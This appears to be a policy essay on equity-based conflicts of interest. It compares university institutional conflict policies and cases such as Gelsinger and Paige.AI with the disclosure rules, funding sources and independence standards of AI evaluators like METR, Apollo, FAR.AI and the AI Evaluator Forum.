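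### What American tax forms already show

Most American nonprofits file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service that anyone can ask to see. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, file Form 990-PF. Public charities, which include private universities and most nonprofits with many donors, file Form 990. The two forms differ greatly in what they show about individual holdings.

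| Question | Form 990-PF (private foundation) | Form 990 (public charity) |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies' shares does it own? | Lists each stock held directly at year-end | Gives totals, normally without company names |
| How much is one holding worth? | Gives a value for each stock | Usually impossible to tell |
| Did it sell shares during the year? | Sometimes lists individual sales with dates | Gives total proceeds and gains |
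| Who donated the shares? | Names large donors | May withhold donors' names |

If a foundation owns $8 million of a chipmaker's stock on the last day of its financial year, its 990-PF lists the company's name and the value of the stock. A charity with the same holding includes it in a total for publicly traded securities, so a reader who sees $31 million on that line can't tell whether it includes the chipmaker. Shares in a private AI company are just as hard to find, because a charity can include them in a total for "closely held equity interests".

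A charity's tax return must describe large noncash gifts, and the public copy normally includes the description unless it would identify the donor. A reader might therefore learn that a charity received 10,000 shares of a particular company, but not whether it kept them.

The 990-PF also has gaps. A foundation that invests through a venture capital fund lists the fund but not the companies the fund holds. The list of stocks covers only the last day of the year, so shares that a foundation acquires in January 2027 and sells that November will not appear on it. The foundation has until May 2028 to file the 2027 list, or November 2028 with an extension, and by then a report on the company may be more than a year old.

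Investors that manage at least $100 million of listed American stocks must also file public quarterly lists of those holdings with the SEC. The Gates trust discloses its Berkshire shares this way. None of these filings connects a holding to a piece of research, so a reader has to suspect a conflict before looking for it.

### Hard cases

A stake in a private company may have no agreed value. Suppose an evaluator owns 40,000 shares of a private AI company. Investors paid $150 a share ten months ago, which would make the stake worth $6 million. Someone recently offered $110 a share, or $4.4 million, and the evaluator's accountant suggests $95, or $3.8 million, because the shares are hard to sell. All three figures are defensible, and an evaluator that wants to look independent will be tempted to report the lowest.

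The federal rule for individual researchers allows a university to state that an interest has no readily determinable value. That is honest but of little use to readers, since the interest could be worth $3,000 or $300 million. The evaluator should disclose the number of shares and the highest recent price, with its date, so that readers can update the figure. If the evaluator has $20 million of other investments, the stake is a serious conflict whether it is valued at the lowest price (16 percent of the endowment) or the highest (23 percent).

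A nonprofit that receives shares from an anonymous donor can name the company without naming the donor. But if the donor is a senior executive of that company, saying only "an anonymous donor" omits the fact readers most need. The nonprofit should disclose the donor's role and whether it expects more gifts. Some donors will object, because "a cofounder" may narrow the possibilities to a handful of people. The nonprofit should then turn down either the gift or the research. Anonymity is most worrying when the nonprofit's director knows who the donor is, and less so when nobody at the nonprofit does, because staff can't try to please someone they can't identify.

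An evaluator that sells its shares in a company a week before publishing a report on it can truthfully write that it owns none, even if it held them while its researchers were choosing the tests and writing the conclusions. For example, an evaluator might sell 20,000 shares at $90, for a total of $1.8 million, and publish a damaging report a week later. If the report lowers the share price by 10 percent, the evaluator has also avoided a loss of $180,000, possibly by trading on its own unpublished findings.

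A disclosure should cover the whole project and some time before it. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers most financial relationships over the previous 36 months. If a contract fixed the date of an equity sale before the research began, the evaluator should mention that too, because it addresses suspicion about the timing.

### A model statement

An organization that still owned shares when it published a report could print something like this on the first page:

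> Example Institute owns common stock in Firm A, whose models this report evaluates. An employee of Firm A donated the shares in January 2027, before the project began. On June 1, 2027, they were worth between $1 million and $5 million, or about 12 percent of the Institute's endowment. An outside manager controls the sale of the shares and must complete it by September 30, 2027, a date the Institute's staff and directors cannot change. Firm A had no right to alter or delay this report.

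With a size band, the institute doesn't have to revise the statement whenever the share price moves. Readers can see from the percentage how much the holding matters to the institute. An organization without an endowment could compare the holding with its annual budget instead.

A disclosure's statements about control over the research may do the most to reassure readers, provided they are true. Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that in a survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by about half when a disclosure said that a company supplying data had the right to review the results, but rose by 12 percent when the company had waived that right.

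The statement leaves out the common assurance that the shares did not influence the findings. The institute can't be sure of that, and its readers can't check it.

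## How far universities followed the guidance

A university that follows the associations' guidance has, at a minimum, a written policy on its own financial interests. Researchers and government inspectors counted these policies in three American studies and never found them at a majority of institutions.

### How many universities have a policy

Susan Ehringhaus of the AAMC, Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and their colleagues published the first national survey in JAMA in 2008. They had surveyed the deans of 125 US medical schools in 2006 and received 86 replies, according to *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, a review of 22 studies by Fabbri, Hone and colleagues (2021). KFF Health News' *38% of U.S. Medical Schools Have Policies To Prevent Conflicts of Interest* reports that 38 percent had a policy, 37 percent planned to write one,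 and 25 percent had none. By then the AAMC's guidance had been available to the schools for more than three years, and Campbell was surprised at how slowly they were moving.

The true share could have been quite different, because 39 of the 125 schools did not reply. It was about 26 percent if none of those 39 had a policy and about 58 percent if all of them did. The lower figure is probably closer, since a dean whose school has no policy has less reason to answer a survey about one.

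Universities had done much better on individual conflicts. In a 2004 AAMC survey that Inside Higher Ed describes, the vast majority had procedures for handling researchers' own financial interests, most likely because federal rules had required such procedures since 1995.

A broader survey followed in 2011, *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees*, by the inspector general's office (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH. According to a summary, Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011), the office drew a random sample of 250 institutions with NIH grants, and 156 responded. Of these, 69 had written policies on institutional conflicts. Among those policies, 10 did not define an institutional conflict, 16 had no process for deciding whether a financial interest created one, and 29 had no committee to review conflicts.

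In a study published in 2016, David Resnik and colleagues looked for publicly available institutional conflict-of-interest policies at the American institutions with the most research funding. Only 28 percent had one, and 15 percent had set up the kind of committee that the AAMC recommends, according to *Managing institutional conflicts* (McCoy, Ward and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Institutions | Method | Share with a policy |
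|---|---|---|---|
| Ehringhaus and colleagues | 125 US medical schools, 2006 | Survey of deans, 86 replies | 38% |
| Inspector general | 250 NIH grantees, report of 2011 | Survey, 156 replies | 44% |
| Resnik and colleagues | 100 top US research institutions, 2014 | Search for public policies | 28% |
| Canadian study in Fabbri and colleagues' review | 74 universities, medical schools and hospitals, 2005–06 | Websites and contact with officials | 55% |

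These figures don't show that American universities dropped their policies between 2011 and 2014, because Resnik and colleagues would have missed a policy kept on an internal website, while the inspector general's staff could learn about it by asking. But 28 percent is a poor result even if the real number was somewhat higher, since the best-funded institutions also license the most inventions and therefore most need a policy.

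The national figures are now old. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2014 count as evidence that only a minority of institutions had policies. Some universities have acted since 2014, including Stanford, which rewrote its policy in 2026. In Europe, surveys from 2018 and 2019 found conflict-of-interest policies that did not address institutional conflicts.

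### Do universities with policies find more conflicts?

The inspector general also asked about financial interests related to NIH grants awarded in fiscal year 2008. Eighteen institutions identified at least 38 institutional conflicts, most commonly because the institution held equity in a private company. Fifteen of the 69 institutions with policies (22 percent) found a conflict, compared with 3 of the 87 without (3 percent).

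If the second group had found conflicts at the same rate as the first, about 19 of them would have reported one. Some of the difference may be real, because a university that licenses many inventions has more conflicts and more reason to write a policy. A small research institute with no patents may have no conflicts and no need for a policy. But some of the 84 institutions that reported no conflicts had probably never looked for any.

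When institutions found a conflict, they most often responded by disclosing it, which is very rarely adequate by itself, according to the 2008 joint report. Of the recommendations in HHS's guidance, they were least likely to have adopted the one about letting an independent organization hold or administer the financial interest.

### Why the law doesn't require a policy

Under the 2008 report, universities had two years, until February 2010, to adopt policies. The associations' guidance is not law, so a university that missed the deadline could keep its federal grants.

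The NIH considered regulating institutional conflicts before the two years were up. In May 2009 it asked the public how a rule might define them and what a university's policy should cover. AAU and AAMC replied in June that regulation was "unwarranted and impracticable". They argued that universities were organized too differently for one rule to fit them all, that governments were also pressing them to work with industry, and that a rule would create a lot of paperwork without helping the NIH oversee research. They also said universities were already dealing with the problem, partly because of the associations' own timetable.

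The last argument was optimistic. The letter named Ehringhaus as the AAMC's contact for questions, and her survey had found policies at only 38 percent of the medical schools that replied. Another 37 percent had said they were planning one, so about three-quarters of those schools would have had policies if they had all followed through. The inspector general's figure of 44 percent covers a wider range of institutions, but it is no sign that this happened.

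In May 2010, HHS proposed a rule that covered only individual researchers. It asked whether it should at least require every institution to have a policy on institutional conflicts, without specifying what the policy should say, and the replies were divided. The final rule, *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), left institutional conflicts out. HHS decided that requiring a policy without specifying its contents would lead to "confusion and inconsistencies", and it thought it needed much more information before it could specify them.

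This was a weak reason to require nothing, since the policies were already inconsistent. In the inspector general's survey, some institutions' policies covered only the institution's own holdings, while others covered only those of its officials. Requiring every institution to have a policy, without specifying its contents, would not have fixed that, but it would have made the institutions without one adopt one. Policy & Medicine also notes that the underlying statute required the department to protect research from the conflicts of both researchers and institutions.

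Policy & Medicine warned that too many mandates might drive universities out of developing medical products. That worry is reasonable for a rule that forces universities to sell valuable shares, but less plausible for one that only requires them to write a policy.

The National Academies recommended in 2009 that the NIH require its grantees to adopt institutional conflict-of-interest policies, and the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended regulation in 2011. The OIG closed its recommendation on April 3, 2024, and recorded it as unimplemented. It is unclear whether the NIH has reconsidered since then.

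A legal requirement would not have guaranteed compliance. The 2011 rule requires institutions to make their policies on individual conflicts public, but HHS OIG later found 1,013 institutions with no such policy on their websites. Two of the office's recommendations for better NIH monitoring were still open in mid-2026.

### Jesse Gelsinger and Genovo

The best-known American case happened before any of this guidance existed. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of a rare disorder that keeps the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. He volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died in September 1999, four days after doctors gave him a modified virus.

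James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a private company, Genovo. The university owned about 5 percent of Genovo, and Wilson and the biotechnology company Biogen also had financial stakes in it. Haarmann and colleagues explain that Genovo funded the institute, which paid for the trial. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, the university's shares were reportedly worth $1.4 million and Wilson's $13.5 million.

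The university's shares were worth little compared with its endowment of several billion dollars. The institute had more to lose, because Genovo was giving it over $4 million a year. A reviewer who looked only at the value of the shares would have missed most of the problem.

Federal rules required the university to manage Wilson's personal conflict but did not cover the university's own shares. A university committee had reviewed Wilson's ties to Genovo in 1995 and allowed them under certain conditions. This safeguard relied on committee members to judge a valuable colleague.

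Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the team had treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's own limit. The team had also not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. Haarmann and colleagues say that the consent process did not disclose the financial interests, while others say that the consent form mentioned them in one sentence and gave no amounts. Nobody proved that these interests caused any of the medical mistakes.

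The FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000, and the university then ended the institute's research on people. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000 to settle federal allegations about the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The AAU and the AAMC set up their task forces within 13 months of Gelsinger's death.

The guidance might not have prevented the trial. Wilson was responsible for the research and held shares in Genovo, which would have triggered a formal review and a presumption against going ahead. But he had helped invent the treatment, so the university could have argued that nobody else was as well qualified, and a committee like the one that met in 1995 might well have agreed.

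A university can also have a serious conflict without owning any shares. Haarmann and colleagues describe the case of Nancy Olivieri, a Toronto researcher who lost her position after trying to warn about safety risks in a trial of a drug made by Apotex. The company had been supporting plans for a new medical center at the University of Toronto, and a university leader had helped it lobby against new drug patent rules.

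### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

By 2018 the guidance was well established, but Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital, still got into trouble over a start-up called Paige.AI. The company, which develops artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer from images of tissue, began operating that February with $25 million from investors. In September, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that it had an exclusive deal to use the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides. The hospital owned part of the company. So did the company's three founders, who were a member of the hospital's board, the chair of its pathology department and the head of one of its laboratories. Three other board members had invested in it.

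No federal rule covered the hospital's own shares. The AAMC's trigger for private equity probably did not apply either, because under federal rules a study of stored slides often does not count as human subjects research if the researchers can't identify the patients. A hospital could therefore give something very valuable to a company it partly owned without meeting the trigger.

The more general definition of an institutional conflict fits the case well. The pathology chair had authority over the doctors whose work had made the archive valuable, and some of those doctors objected to the deal. A firewall between the investment office and the laboratories would not have helped, because people with a stake in the company sat on the board that oversaw both. The main complaint was that a few insiders could profit from patients' tissue and colleagues' work. The reports did not show that anyone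 had distorted a study or harmed a patient.

After the reports, the pathology chair said he would give up his stake. In January 2019 the hospital barred its top executives from serving on the boards of drug and health care companies, and it limited how they and its leading researchers could profit from work done at the hospital. These changes also responded to a separate scandal over its chief medical officer, who had resigned after failing to disclose payments from industry. In April an outside review found that hospital officials had repeatedly violated existing conflict-of-interest policies, a problem that a count of policies could have missed.

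### Do the policies reduce bias?

Counting policies shows only whether universities wrote them. Scientific American wrote in its report on the 2006 survey that it was unclear whether medical schools enforced their policies and there were no data on whether weak oversight was damaging research.

That had hardly changed more than a decade later. Fabbri and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2020 for studies that measured how conflict-of-interest policies affected research, such as by counting the trials a school ran before and after adopting one. None of the 22 studies they included did. Of the 48 publications on institutional conflicts in health research that Haarmann and colleagues reviewed, 37 recommended institutional policies and oversight. But most of the empirical work described cases, and there was limited evidence that the recommended measures work. Cases like Gelsinger's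 can show how a safeguard fails, but not how often safeguards succeed, because trials in which nothing goes wrong rarely become case studies.

The best evidence on daily practice comes from McCoy and colleagues, who interviewed 25 administrators responsible for conflicts of interest or research integrity at well-funded American institutions in 2021. When asked what would improve their work, the administrators mentioned better communication with the licensing office far more often than better policies. One said their university's policies and processes were not the best, but a good relationship with the licensing staff filled some of the gaps. Another said they learned of conflicts only after the university had booked a clinical trial and assigned the researcher to it, which made changes harder and delayed the study.

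One interview supports Lita Nelsen's warning about running a licensing office like an outside business. An administrator described a university that had hired people from the corporate world to run its licensing. According to the administrator, the new hires showed little understanding of how serious research on human subjects is and told the conflicts staff very little. The university eventually went back to hiring people with academic backgrounds. This is one person's account, and conflicts officers have their own reasons to complain about the licensing office. Still, it suggests that a university with a sound policy can miss many of its conflicts because nobody tells the conflicts staff about a deal.

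A trial that runs at many hospitals would allow a more direct test. Suppose 20 hospitals test the same drug under the same protocol, and four of them own shares in its maker. Researchers could check whether those four report better results or fewer side effects than the other 16. They could then repeat the comparison across many trials to see whether the gap is smaller at hospitals with strict policies. They would need to know which hospitals owned shares at the time, and most hospitals don't publish that.

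## What AI safety organizations and their funders have adopted

Most conflict-of-interest rules that AI safety organizations publish concern the money they take from AI companies or the personal finances of their staff. Few cover shares that the organization itself might own, and even fewer cover shares that its funders own. This omission was easier to excuse when the leading AI companies were private and hardly anyone could donate stock in them. Anthropic's shares now trade on an exchange, and some of the field's main donors invested in the company early.

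### Paid work, donations and free tokens

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", meaning people who work for the developers of the most advanced models.

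The rule about employees could cost METR a lot of money, since Anthropic's staff had pledged roughly $23 billion of stock to charity by November 2026. It covers donations made at an employee's direction, so an employee presumably can't avoid the rule by recommending a grant from a donor-advised fund.

The rule is less clear about former employees and pooled funds. Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic in March and offers METR $1 million of Anthropic stock in June. The gift would create much the same conflict as one from a current employee. METR also takes money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, where staff decide which groups receive the donors' combined money. If an Anthropic employee gives $2 million to such a fund and the fund gives METR $500,000, the employee hasn't directed the donation. Allowing this seems sensible as long as the fund has many donors and METR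 doesn't try to please any of them.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used for anything other than testing the supplier's own models amount to a gift.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, their main product, which it could resell for many millions of dollars. Gyges is sure that METR would never resell them, and METR can't pay salaries in tokens, so the resale price exaggerates the conflict. A better measure is how much work METR would have to drop, or pay for itself, if a company stopped supplying tokens.

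In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as they would in an established industry. It generally asks clients to pay market value, but it refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. Apart from evaluation contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

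Apollo's approach is close to how financial auditors operate. If a company pays the $300,000 price of a test and adds a $2 million grant, it may reasonably hope for more than the test. But even without such grants, Apollo has a reason to keep its clients, and its published norms do not limit how much of its income may come from one of them.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, limits funding from AI developers to 10 percent of its annual revenue, including money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. It charges developers market rates where practical so that it doesn't subsidize them. If FAR.AI had revenue of $20 million and every developer canceled its contracts, it would lose at most $2 million.

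A revenue cap works less well for shares. Suppose a developer gave FAR.AI $1 million of its stock. The gift would fit under the cap in the year it arrived. If the stock then rose tenfold, FAR.AI would own a $10 million stake in a company it studies, but the cap would not apply to the gain because it did not come from the developer.

### Rules for staff

Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Recusal wouldn't help if Apollo itself owned stock in the company, and its published norms don't address that case. Its rule about investments covers only companies that want to invest in Apollo.

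METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test for staff from METR's full policy. Staff write down every detail of a potential conflict and what the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

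The test resembles the AAMC's question of what might reasonably appear to affect research, but it is easier to apply because writing out the details forces people to consider how those details would look in print. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react, and they may be generous, especially to colleagues they like.

Some of their ties to AI companies are social. Rules about money can't fix these, because a researcher can sell stock in a friend's company but can hardly be asked to end the friendship. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candor but thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw.

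Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, had a more elaborate policy for its staff, according to a public summary it posted in 2025. Staff who investigated grants had to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team could then require an investigator to disclose them to the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw. Staff could not trade in companies on a restricted list, and they had to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they couldn't politely refuse.

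The policy defines a conflict as one between "an individual's private interests" and that person's work for the organization. An investigator must therefore report a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee, but the definition does not cover a funder's AI stock, regardless of the amount.

| Organization | Staff | Income from AI companies | The organization's own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mitigates conflicts or discloses them | Refuses company money and employees' donations, accepts free tokens | No rule in its website summary |
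| Apollo Research | Recuses staff with a financial interest | Accepts market-rate contracts, refuses other grants and investments | No rule in its published norms |
| FAR.AI | No rule in its consulting policy | Caps it at 10% of revenue | No rule in its consulting policy |
| Open Philanthropy | Requires disclosure and sometimes recusal, restricts trading | No rule in its public summary | No rule in its public summary |

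An organization may lack a public rule about shares because it has never owned any, or because the rule is in an internal document, and outsiders can't easily tell which. FAR.AI, for example, posts its Forms 990 for 2022 to 2024, but that form doesn't normally list the companies a charity has invested in.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have also tried to write common rules. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside organizations that test AI systems. The Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

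According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), AEF-1 bars the company whose system is being tested from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity that the company's competitors hold in the evaluator.

The standard thus bans control and relies on disclosure for most other ties. If an evaluator owned $5 million of stock in a company it was testing, the company would not control the evaluator, so the ban would not apply. The evaluator would presumably have to disclose the conflict under the general duty to do so, but it could then keep the shares and do the test, which neither the auditors' rule nor the AAMC's presumption would normally allow.

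Even this would improve on common practice, since *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with stricter conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Under *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), no frontier AI company should own or govern such an evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with these companies and should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, all in a personal capacity.

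The letter's conditions don't mention evaluators that own shares in AI companies. The wording about rewards that depend on the findings more naturally describes a fee or bonus that the company promises, and an evaluator that wanted to keep its shares would read it that way. It could be argued that the wording also covers shares, since a favorable report may raise their price.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

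Bak-Coleman's first post, in November 2026, traced the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities funded by AI investors. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His second post, on December 3, is mostly about what that 19-page document misses. He complains that AEF-1 cites 39 works, nearly all about AI and about a third by its own authors, and that it seems to have been written without consulting the long literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

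One objection is that the checklist covers only evaluation staff who also currently work for the company or its direct competitors. It misses someone who quit last month or is waiting for a job offer. Scientific journals cover a longer period; PNAS, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. This matters for equity too, because people who leave an AI company may well keep the stock they earned there.

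Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. An evaluator on its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist in that report did not mention his recent job at OpenAI.

Cunningham's case is better evidence for a longer look-back period than the first example, because METR disclosed the talks in the assessment under the general duty to disclose, even though the specific question had missed them. Bak-Coleman seems to allow for this, since he complains that no "specific prompt" would catch such cases. But a general duty works only if the evaluator recognizes the conflict, and a checklist is meant to help when people don't.

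Another objection is that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under test but does not expressly forbid control by that company's competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

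Anthropic, the AI company, owns part of Goodfire, the evaluator, which is the reverse of a university owning shares in a drug maker it studies. Goodfire doesn't automatically gain when Anthropic does well, but it might still want to please an investor that could put in more money later, and a harsh report on OpenAI might do that. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology take a middle course when they write treatment guidelines, letting a panelist with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

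Bak-Coleman also worries about relatives. A founder of an AI company could give shares to a sister, leave, and start an evaluation organization, and no question on the checklist would reveal this. That is a real gap, though any rule about relatives needs a limit. The rules for financial auditors cover immediate family, but readers would learn very little from a second cousin's holdings.

He says evaluators may also soften a report so that the company invites them back, another problem that disclosure can't solve. Even an evaluator with no shares, fees or friends at the company would have this incentive.

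### Anthropic's criterion and the White House Accord

Anthropic has proposed a stricter rule on shares than the Forum did. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators, who "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* had also named equity as a threat to independence, along with bonuses tied to an AI company's financial performance.

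This criterion resembles the ban for financial auditors, but no regulator enforces it. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, so it can also decide whether they meet the criterion. The criterion would also need more detail to be enforceable. For example, an evaluator's employee may own $300 of Anthropic stock through a retirement fund, which surely shouldn't matter. The quoted wording also allows an evaluator of Anthropic's models to own shares in a competitor such as OpenAI.

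One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, does not fit the criterion neatly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models, its safeguards and how well the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although the company thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

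Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. It may depend more on the programming tool, which gives it a business interest in staying on good terms with the supplier. The Forum published its letter on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition about other significant business. It could pass a strict test on share ownership and still be less independent than an evaluator who owns a few thousand dollars of stock.

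Another limit of ownership rules is that they don't address a company's control over what an evaluator publishes. METR's team also has employee-like access to Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. Under an approach it had set out that October, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material.

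METR used that right at the top of its report, which is modest evidence that it will publish things a company might prefer to leave out. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, so doubts about METR's funding are more damaging than they would be if anyone could check the evidence.

In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). How much this achieves depends on what "independent" means in practice. The standard for financial auditors would require an evaluator to sell its shares in the company before starting work, while AEF-1 may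 only require it to disclose them.

### What the funders own

A nonprofit that owns no shares may still rely on a donor who owns many. Critics raised this point in 2026, partly because several evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that opponents had attacked some evaluators over these ties.

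The largest case involves Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a main funder of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In a social media post, Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, that the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

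These figures are unconfirmed, and Bass is a hostile critic who was calling for a congressional investigation. If they are right, the stake grew more than fifteenfold. Even so, $7.7 billion would be only about 0.5 percent of Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard reported for the company's stock market debut. Good Ventures would therefore have little power over Anthropic, but the amount it can give away would depend heavily on Anthropic's share price.

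Good Ventures is a private foundation, so its Form 990-PF could show which stocks it holds. If its financial year is the calendar year, the list for 2026 may not appear until November 2027. The form wouldn't show who decides when to sell the stocks. It could be Moskovitz, the foundation's board or an outside manager.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested in the same early Anthropic funding round as Moskovitz. He also pays for many of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and METR lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support. The fund's grants grew from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

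Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, and that his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when his investments should do best. He has also acknowledged that the amount he gives rises and falls with his wealth. He hesitated before investing in Anthropic, partly because people might take it as approval.

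Anthropic may become a funder of this kind. It plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion of stock. If the company's value then rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would own 7 percent, worth $157.5 billion. A nonprofit that relied on the fund's grants would then have a stronger financial interest in Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder, whose stock would have risen by only half.

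Anthropic owns the fund outright, so a grant from the fund would be company money. An evaluator that refuses company money should refuse the grant, and FAR.AI would presumably have to count it toward its 10 percent cap.

### How much does a funder's stake matter?

Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". This is literally wrong, because when a foundation sells Anthropic shares on the stock market, the money comes from the buyer, not Anthropic. METR names many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and a British government institute. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving aren't on METR's list, although the list is incomplete and gives no amounts.

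Gyges describes a less direct route, in which Coefficient Giving funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but admits having no proof. If RAND's staff chose METR on their own, the grant was about as close to arm's length as philanthropy gets, but RAND's involvement did very little to separate METR from Coefficient Giving if the funding terms left only one plausible recipient.

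Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the research center from which METR split off and used to employ several prominent METR staff members.

A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the financial incentive. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets $5 million of it from a foundation with 60 percent of its assets in one AI company. The evaluator publishes a damaging report, and the company's share price falls by 20 percent, a large drop for one report. The foundation loses 12 percent of its assets. If it cuts all its grants by the same proportion, the evaluator loses $600,000, or 3 percent of its budget. If the evaluator itself owned $36 million of the stock, it would lose $7.2 million.

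The evaluator would lose $5 million, a quarter of its budget, if the report annoyed the foundation enough to end the grant. That is far more than it would lose if a fall in the company's share price left the foundation with less to give. So a funder's stake matters mainly because the funder might favor grantees who are kind to the company.

The best reason to think a foundation like Good Ventures wouldn't do that is that its money is already committed to charity. Nobody at the foundation can spend the gains on themselves, and a donor who funds AI safety to prevent a disaster needs to hear about the danger even if the news lowers the share price. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some of these billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and he thinks that reply misses the structural problem.

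Transferring Anthropic stock to a foundation isn't enough to remove the conflict of interest. It removes the donor's personal interest but gives the foundation an institutional one, much like that of a university whose endowment owns stock in a drug maker. American universities needed rules about such holdings even though the gains couldn't be put to private use. The foundation's staff may also come to believe sincerely that Anthropic's success is good for safety, a belief that suits them because that success has just increased their grant budget.

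Diversification is a better defense, if it is real, and the US government accepts it for its own officials. An evaluator with ten funders of similar size, only one of them heavily invested in AI, could survive losing that funder. A funder with 2 percent of its assets in an AI company also has little reason to care what an evaluator writes about that company. But this defense wouldn't work for a foundation with most of its portfolio in Anthropic, as Bass alleges Good Ventures has.

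A rule against taking money from any donor with AI shares would leave evaluators with governments and very few other funders. Wealth from AI is becoming a large part of American philanthropy. Pollard cites an estimate that the valuations of leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Many other foundations hold shares in AI companies through ordinary stock funds.

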